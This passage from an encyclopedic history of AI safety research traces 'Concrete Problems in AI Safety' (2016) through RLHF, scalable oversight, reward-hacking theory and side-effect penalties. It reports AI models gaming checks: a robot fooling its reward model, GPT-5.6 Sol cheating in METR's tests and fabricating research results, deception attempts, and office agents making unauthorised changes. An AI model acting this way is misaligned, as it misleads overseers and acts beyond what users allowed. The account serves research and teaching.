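Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of its training rounds, or episodes, but researchers judge it by its reward in all of them. An agent could ignore the episodes without a visible reward, but it would learn very slowly. A better agent trains a second model to predict the missing rewards from what it can observe, and learns from those predictions too. It might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the result of a full inspection,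 and later that visible dirt, which is easier to check, is also a useful guide. In the more promising variant, the agent also chooses which episodes a person evaluates.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that this arrangement could discourage deception. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the user's cheerful reaction a less reliable guide to the true reward, and the agent needs reliable guides. This works only if the careful inspection includes looking under the rug. Otherwise, the agent will learn that hidden dirt is acceptable, and more predictions based on the same inspections won't correct the mistake.

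"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one agent sets broad tasks and rewards other agents for carrying them out. A person would then have to supervise only the top agent, and only occasionally. The paper noted in a footnote that the lower agents might fail to serve the top agent's real goals, which would repeat the original problem between agents.

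Researchers could begin the suggested experiments at once. An agent would learn to balance a pole while seeing its reward in only a random 10% of episodes, and researchers would check whether it learned nearly as fast as usual. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that this would work and proposed Atari games as the next step. It added that success would also help people with no interest in safety, because feedback is expensive in ordinary machine learning too.

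### Safe exploration and distributional shift

A robot learning to mop has to try different methods, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Standard learning algorithms explore by occasionally choosing a random action, or by treating untried actions as promising. Neither approach distinguishes trying a new way of mopping from putting the mop into a socket. More sophisticated exploration could be even worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that makes a single random mistake.

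Engineers usually dealt with this by adding fixed rules. A learning helicopter, for instance, might have a rule that it must climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules are enough when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write all the rules needed for a system that runs a power grid.

Researchers had already studied safe exploration more than any of the other four problems, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused mainly on how to bring existing methods into deep reinforcement learning. An agent could start from expert demonstrations, or do most of its dangerous learning in simulation. It could also explore freely within limits where any mistake is recoverable, as a drone can when it is high above the ground. A person could approve risky actions, but the agent may act too often or too fast for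 anyone to keep up, and it must first recognise which actions are risky. The paper proposed an experiment using a collection of simulated worlds with many kinds of hazard, so that an agent could not do well by learning to avoid only one.

Distributional shift affects the robot when it moves to a new workplace. If it learned to use harsh chemicals on a factory floor, it may ruin an office carpet. If it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a system in new conditions should usually perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. The paper emphasizes the second goal, because people have no reason to check a system that is confidently wrong.

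"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" goes into more mathematical detail on distributional shift than on any other problem. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of the training data and *p*\* the distribution in use, with *x* for an input and *y* for the correct output. The standard reweighting method gives each training example a weight of *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). If accented speech makes up 1% of a speech recogniser's training recordings and 50% of what it hears in use, each accented recording gets a weight of 50. Out of 10,000 training recordings, 100 then carry half the total weight, so a few odd ones can distort the result. The method also assumes that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), meaning that the same input has the same correct output in both settings. Testing this assumption requires correct outputs from the new setting, which are usually unavailable.

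Amodei and colleagues were therefore interested in methods that assume less. One of these, unsupervised risk estimation, aims to estimate how often a system is wrong without using any correct answers. For example, suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong with the same probability *e*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they disagree on 18% of questions, then *e* is 10%, provided that they are right more often than not. The method is weakest when errors are not independent. Two speech recognisers trained without any Scottish accents may make the same mistakes and so agree, and the estimate will then be much too low.

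"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and testing it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser's confidence would have to match its accuracy, even if it transcribed that speech poorly.

### How the authors placed their work

The introduction cites Bostrom's book as an example of public discussion that had dwelt on "extreme scenarios". Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They did not say that the scenarios were impossible. In a short paragraph near the end, headed "Futurist Community", they credited Bostrom's institute in Oxford and MIRI with studying the safety of very advanced AI, MIRI at "a more philosophical level", and noted that neither had done much with modern machine learning.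 They described their own work as empirical and likely to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", but also described the five problems as "minor issues today". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. The case for the paper therefore still depended on a forecast that learning systems would become considerably more capable and work with less supervision, though not that they would become superintelligent.

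Two of the paper's authors had already written informally about safety, and both had discussed much more powerful systems. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) argued that machine learning did not yet meet the standard of care expected of bridge builders. He cited a program for recognising names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked very similar. He then asked whether AI needed extra precautions, considering only dangers to a large fraction of the world's population, and tentatively concluded that it did.

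One of Steinhardt's reasons was that a system can learn facts more easily than values. An AI with a false belief will make wrong predictions and may notice, but it might never get evidence that its values are wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers the fragile systems in his essay and much of his concern with badly chosen goals, but is not limited to global harm.

The section on scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano. With support from his Future of Life Institute grant, he had been using *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a collection of what he called speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI, to write about how to control learning systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, he believed that people must learn to measure how well machines do what humans want even as those machines surpass human intelligence.

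Amodei described his motives in the podcast that Conn transcribed. They began with the speech recognisers he had built, which did very well on clear recordings of unaccented Americans and terribly on accents or noise. At Google he learned that its photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, which he put down partly to training data that contained too few of them. He looked for research on such failures and found it scattered among fields that had little to do with one another. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to stay with systems that existed or soon would. He was looking for a "middle space" between the scattered technical papers and the writing about the far future.

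He called his difference with people who worried about long-term risk "more tactical". He wanted to propose a problem, test whether a real system had it, and revise the idea based on the result. He also said that if the paper's problems arose in a system more powerful than humans, they would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described. He had some reason to stress this common ground, since the institute that ran the podcast he was speaking on cared about those scenarios. But his statement fits what Steinhardt and Christiano had written before.

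Years later, Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah helped to start, published a conversation among its founders as *Building Anthropic*. In it, the group recalled that the paper had been "almost a kind of political project". It was meant to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable and to get credible researchers from several institutions to sign their names to them. One author had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. That author thought that the choice of problems had not held up very well, and that the paper mattered more for the agreement it had built.

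### Accidents in organisations

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argued that the 2016 paper's example of a cleaning robot, set in an office with no manager, budget or deadline, leaves out much of what causes accidents. Raji and Dobbe were at the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. They compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems, safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, with failures of real systems.

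For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. In March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator, who was there to take over, was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

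In May 2016, a Tesla in Florida drove into the side of a truck because its Autopilot system did not distinguish the white trailer from the sky. The car gave no warning and did not brake. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but did not, and investigators named overreliance on automation as one of the causes. In both crashes a person could have intervened, so a designer could have counted the requirement for human oversight as met.

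Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, which exposed subscribers' private records in a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. They used it to show that a system's owner can have interests that conflict with other people's, and may carry on despite knowing this. They also counted harms that occur before a system makes any decisions, such as low pay for the workers who label training data and the energy used in training.

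For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe used the example of a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patients' records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe added that when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, on evidence that included only four lung cancer patients, Watson did not change its recommendations. This example illustrates the weakness of learning from guidelines, but it cannot explain why the Houston project failed, because they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the project's end.

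In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", a response to the 2016 paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe concluded that investigators hardly ever trace the failures of deployed AI systems to a technical malfunction alone. They argued that safety researchers should therefore start from real cases, study how engineers build and maintain systems in practice, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

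Amodei and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to explain everything that goes wrong with AI. They named privacy and fairness as separate subjects, and they wrote that methods for limiting side effects would not replace testing or careful thought about each system. The Netflix case is not an accident by their definition, because no software behaved in an unintended way. The crashes fit their list better than Raji and Dobbe allowed. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, or a white trailer against a bright sky, and gives no warning that it is uncertain seems to be a case of distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Inattentive drivers and lax managers were dangerous because the software failed silently, and software that could detect its own uncertainty might have saved both lives.

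This reply holds for the software, but not for the paper's treatment of supervision. Several of its remedies end with the system asking a person for help, and the obstacles it considers are that people are expensive and slow. In Tempe the company had already paid for a person to sit in the car, and she was not watching the road. Solving scalable oversight as the paper poses it would not address a supervisor's inattention. Schulman and Steinhardt, who both co-wrote the 2016 paper, later contributed to a broader agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which made the hazards of deployment a separate category alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment.

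## How researchers took up the five problems

Amodei and colleagues claimed that machine learning researchers could start work on the five problems straight away, and over the next ten years researchers ran experiments on all five. Work on scalable oversight advanced the most, moving from simulated robots to commercial chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of the later evidence on reward hacking also came from work with this method.

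### Learning from human preferences

A year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", two of its authors, Christiano and Amodei, worked with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind on a way to supervise an agent with little human effort. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained without ever seeing the task's own reward. "Concrete Problems" had suggested experiments in which the agent would see that reward occasionally.

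In place of the missing reward, a person compared video clips of the agent. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised and tried to earn more reward. The system picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the person marked which was better, or that they were equally good or impossible to compare. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its output was the agent's reward.

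To turn choices into rewards, the method assumes that people usually prefer the clip with the higher reward, and do so more reliably when the gap is large. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Rewards of 2 and 1 give clip 1 a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, chance of being picked. Rewards of 10 and 9 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. If the person picks clip 2, training slightly raises *r*₂ and slightly lowers *r*₁. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even a careful person makes mistakes when the right answer is obvious.

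"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained several reward models on different samples of the human comparisons, then asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the models disagreed most. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had recommended something similar, letting the agent choose which episodes a person evaluates. The method helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

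The tests included eight simulated robotics tasks and the seven Atari games that DeepMind had used in 2013. In the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train an agent that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The people making the comparisons were mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and their answers were usually only slightly less useful than those of a program that knew the true reward.

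The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score. People gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, which helped because an untrained agent driving at random rarely overtakes one. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent improved a lot but did not match ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the comparisons came from the program. In Q\*bert, the agent trained with human feedback did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

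The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves made in less than an hour.

All this took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing $25. Reducing the human labour further would therefore have saved little. This is an impressive answer to the problem of cost raised in 2016, but each result with human feedback came from a single run, so it is hard to tell how much was luck.

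In one test, a program that knew the true reward gave all its comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. As the agent changed, it reached situations unlike those in the early clips, and the reward model scored these new situations unreliably. This was distributional shift within the supervision system. The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons throughout training.

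More comparisons don't help if the person can't see what is wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment from 2017, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object tricked the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera.

In 2019 OpenAI researchers, again including Christiano and Amodei, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. Instead of two clips, a person compares two responses to the same prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarising, answering questions and general assistance among the later uses. In 2022 OpenAI built InstructGPT to follow instructions. OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate answers written by people. It then trained a reward model, itself a language model with an extra output for the score,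 on comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to score well. The technique is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Supervisors who know less than the system

In the 2016 example of the cleaning robot, the supervisor was short of time but could have judged the robot's work correctly by looking carefully. Research on scalable oversight has since moved towards a harder case, in which a person comparing two long proofs or two large computer programs may be unable to tell which is better, however long they look. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the aim of this research as enabling weaker but trustworthy supervisors, human or machine, to constrain stronger systems.

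Several of the proposals help the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Iterated amplification, another of Christiano's ideas, breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can make, then combines them. Constitutional AI replaces some human comparisons with ones made by an AI following written principles. Process supervision has people or programs judge each step of the reasoning, which in mathematics has worked better than judging only the final answer.

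Other researchers study what happens when the supervisor remains weaker than the system it supervises. Those working on weak-to-strong generalisation train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, to find out how much of the strong model's ability this training brings out. Those working on AI control assume that the system may be trying to get around its supervisors, and look for procedures that would still be safe if it were.

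Overman and Bayati think that most of this research offers experimental results without guarantees and deals with single answers more than long series of actions. They had some reason to stress these gaps, since they were introducing a method meant to fill both, but the second is important now that language models work as agents. Their own experiments used weak models to supervise a stronger one on coding tasks where researchers could check the outcome. A good result on such tasks is encouraging, but the method is most needed for tasks where nobody can check the outcome.

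For some tasks, developers can replace human judgement with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the result, for example by running tests on code the model has written. The scoring can be repeated millions of times at little cost. But Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that such a reward depends only on the outcome. An agent that settles a billing dispute by skipping the bank's identity checks gets the full reward, and so may settle more disputes that way. Automatic scoring therefore solves the problem of expensive supervision but creates more opportunities for reward hacking.

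### Reward hacking, defined and measured

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had explained reward hacking mainly through examples. Skalse and colleagues gave what they describe as its first formal definition. It involves a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the agent actually receives. Write *J*(π) for the reward that an agent can expect if it follows the policy π, a rule for choosing actions. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

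*J*(π) < *J*(π′) for the proxy, but *J*(π) > *J*(π′) for the true reward.

An agent that switches from π to π′ improves its score and makes the real result worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would much rather have those two clean. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

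This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. The main theorem shows more generally that if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and a corrected version of a more hopeful one. In the corrected version, if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, some useful and unhackable proxy exists except in special cases.

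The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if a single bad pair of policies exists, even if no training process would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was conservative. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to engineers' practical concerns. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so that optimisation has left the designer worse off. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two.

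Gao and two colleagues, including Schulman, a co-author of the 2016 paper, measured how this happens with learned rewards. Using people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

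One way to optimise is best-of-*n*: generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. As *n* grows, the answers become less like those the model would normally give. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With *d* for its square root, the gold score followed the formula

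*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for illustration, the gold score rises from 0 to a peak of 2 at *d* = 2, and is back to 0 at *d* = 4. All the improvement has gone by then, although the proxy's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what would happen up to 60,000.

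Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model did not make it worse. This is surprising because Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that faults in a reward would matter more as agents became more capable. But this part of the study compared only two sizes of model, and both only wrote answers to prompts, while an agent that can act on a computer has many more ways to exploit a mistake.

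A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty helped no more than stopping the training early, though they warned that other settings might give a different result. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of automatic checkers that make mistakes, gives a reason to doubt such penalties. They limit how far the model moves but do not control whether it moves towards correct answers or towards ones that fool the checker.

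Later work suggests that the rise and fall also occurs in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a new formula that accounts for the amount of comparison data, and tested it with a much larger gold model. Studies with a gold model use it in place of human judgement, so they can't detect faults that both people and the gold model would miss.

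By 2026 reward hacking had become a practical obstacle to measuring what the most capable models could do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow.

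| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR usually counts such attempts as failures. That puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released several months earlier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

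The score in METR's tests was not a reward, because nobody was training the model on it. The model may have learned the habit in training, where passing tests earns reward, but METR's results don't show where it came from. Regardless, the model got a good score in a way that defeated the test's purpose, as the 2016 paper described.

METR also mentions incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Danaher had drawn much the same lesson from Bostrom's book in 2014, when there was no such system to test. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review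 did not change its conclusions.

### Side effects, from impact to permission

Early research on side effects built closely on the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues had suggested penalising a robot for making the room different from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that this penalty can lead a robot to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change. To avoid the penalty, the robot puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

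Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, called this offsetting. They avoided it by comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The method also has to project both situations forward in time, or it would miss damage that an action causes several steps later.

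They also changed how the penalty measures a difference. Earlier work on safe exploration often checked whether the agent could still return to some earlier state. It can't after breaking one vase, and it can't after breaking a hundred, so once it has broken one, the rest are free. Relative reachability counts how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

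Here *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the state used for comparison, and *R* measures how easily the robot can get from one state to another. Two vases, each either intact or broken, have four possible states. Breaking one vase rules out the two states in which it is intact, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is 3/4.

In experiments on tiny grid worlds, this combination avoided offsetting, distinguished large damage from small, and left other people's activities alone. But the exact calculation considers every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues said was impractical in anything more complex than a grid world. Choosing a passive action also remained a problem. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so a car compared with that baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

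Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to its task, and loses reward for any action that makes it much better or worse at achieving them:

penalised reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, no action)|

*Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Smashing a machine makes it harder to achieve almost any goal that involves the machine, so the designer doesn't need to know which goals matter. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's thesis, reports that even randomly chosen auxiliary goals worked in small environments.

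*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The game takes place on a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places, and its side effects are the green patterns it disturbs. With a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, the agent caused 28% to about 75% as many side effects as an unpenalised agent, depending on the task. It earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on two of the four tasks, the same on one and less on one.

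This work made progress on a problem that had looked almost philosophical, but Turner and colleagues mostly tested the agents in the environments they had trained in. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

As far as published work shows, developers have not generally used these penalties to train language-model agents. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training penalties for overlong answers, badly formatted output and mistakes in using tools, but these do not measure what the agent has changed in its environment. *Learning to Undo* (2025) does penalise irreversible actions, but in problems small enough for a table to hold a value for every state and action.

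The closest descendant works after training. Overman and Bayati kept the form of Turner's penalty and replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller language models. Each overseer scores the action that the agent proposes and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the total difference between the scores. The strength of the penalty changes with experience:

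new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95, and 19 harmless actions bring it back down. In tests on software repairs and on games that score unethical behaviour, the rate of harm was close to the target. The guarantee requires someone to notice any harm after each action, and it covers only the long-run rate, so the first harmful action could still be a disaster.

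Other recent methods check whether an action breaks a rule or exceeds the user's instructions. Li and Shi used a program to detect specific bad actions, such as destructive commands, and penalised the agent for each one. In tests with a small language model on command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the test can't show whether the penalty would work as well on a capable agent. Agents trained on the penalty alone learned to do nothing, as Turner's agents did under a very strong penalty. *POLAR* (2026) checks whether a later action could undo or compensate for each action an agent proposes.

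In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and three other institutions tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs.

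The models did worst when a request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. They had been told to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they went ahead anyway. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. Ability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.4 caused collateral damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. These figures measure disobedience more than harm, since an unauthorised comment on a ticket may do no damage.

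*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, and calls it a "harmful success" when an agent finishes a harmless task but does damage along the way. Breaking the vase while delivering the box would count. In 2016, however, researchers hoped to find a penalty that would protect the vase without anyone having to mention it. The office benchmark works because an email system allows a limited set of actions, so the benchmark's designers could list the ones the user had permitted. That is useful for software, but nobody has a similar list for a robot in a real office.

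### Safe exploration and distributional shift

Researchers were already working on safe exploration and distributional shift in 2016, and they seem to have driven most of the later progress on safe exploration. The survey of earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues includes constraints on what a learner may do, penalties for risk, and methods that keep the agent able to return to where it started. Much of this work came from robotics and control engineering, where a mistake can destroy the equipment. One project from 2012 used guarantees from control theory to keep a small drone safe while it learned to follow a target on the ground. Similar work continued after 2016, including a method for robots to learn to reset themselves between attempts.

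Researchers studying side effects borrowed from this literature and criticised it. Krakovna and colleagues objected that explicit safety limits have to be written for each task. They also objected that penalising risk protects the agent from low reward but doesn't protect anything the reward leaves out. For example, a robot whose reward doesn't cover vases could avoid low reward while exploring and still break them.

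Safe exploration mattered less to the development of language models than readers of the 2016 paper might have expected. As Li and Shi note, these models learned largely from mathematics, coding problems and simulated games, where a failed attempt does little harm and the system can start again. The problem returns when an agent learns from live dealings with people, because it cannot undo a phone call. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, has a commercial reason to care about this, but their experiments used simulated calls.

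Work on distributional shift is harder to credit to any one group. In the podcast that Conn transcribed, Amodei said that much of the earlier work on the paper's problems was old, often specific to one application, and in need of updating for neural networks. Safety researchers did some of that updating, but they often encountered distributional shift while working on another problem, as with the Pong agent whose reward model had seen only early clips. The paper advised that a system in unfamiliar conditions should notice when it is unsure and ask for help, which remains hard to achieve. The office agents failed to do this when they guessed which email to forward, although they faced ambiguity rather than a new environment.

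### How tractable the problems were

Researchers could start work on the five problems, and they got results that others could repeat and improve. Scalable oversight and reward hacking became ordinary research topics, partly because companies needed the results. Training language models on people's comparisons of their answers made them better assistants, and a model that exploits flaws in its tests is a worse product as well as less safe. Safe exploration and distributional shift were already ordinary topics, and would probably have developed much the same without the 2016 paper.

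The general penalty on impact had no comparable users, and it gradually dropped out of work on the most capable systems. Most of the new interest in side effects came only when language models began to send emails and delete files, and by then researchers were mainly asking whether the user had given permission. The meaning of scalable oversight also changed, from saving a competent supervisor's time to helping a supervisor who may not understand the work. Researchers largely solved the practical problem of saving supervisors' time within about a year, but the part that most concerned Christiano, judging the work of machines more intelligent than people, is still open.

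## Provably beneficial AI at Berkeley

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats a badly chosen objective as a fault for designers to guard against. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared the same month, June 2016, proposed that designers stop giving machines a fixed objective. The machine would instead try to maximise a person's reward without initially knowing what that person wanted. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, had worked on the 2015 open letter and hoped to prove mathematically that such machines would benefit people.

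That August, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes its focus as value alignment, which means getting a machine to pursue what people really want. Seven co-investigators joined him, according to *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a post from TerraSwarm, another Berkeley research project. They were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Abbeel had co-written the 2012 paper on exploring rovers.

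Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (2016), which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. It wanted an academic centre that would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and the Future of Life Institute also gave grants. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years.

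### Russell's case and his three principles

Russell thought AI had started from the wrong definition of intelligence. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) gave the usual definition, that a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Researchers had adapted this from a definition of human intelligence. But a machine, unlike a person, has no objectives until somebody supplies them, and a more intelligent machine will pursue a wrong objective more effectively. Control theory, economics and statistics also rely on supplied objectives, as did the first three editions of Russell's own textbook. He wanted the field to aim for machines whose actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

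This was a demand on the whole of AI research and not only on safety specialists. Russell (2017) called on researchers to "reorient the general thrust of AI research", as he had when he opened MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* in May 2016. He offered three principles for the new kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
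3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

In 2017 Russell wrote "values" where he later wrote "preferences". The later word has a weaker meaning, since a preference is only a ranking of outcomes and may be selfish or petty. The second principle follows from his view of the first. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people cannot necessarily put their values into words, so a machine that must pursue those values will be unsure what they are.

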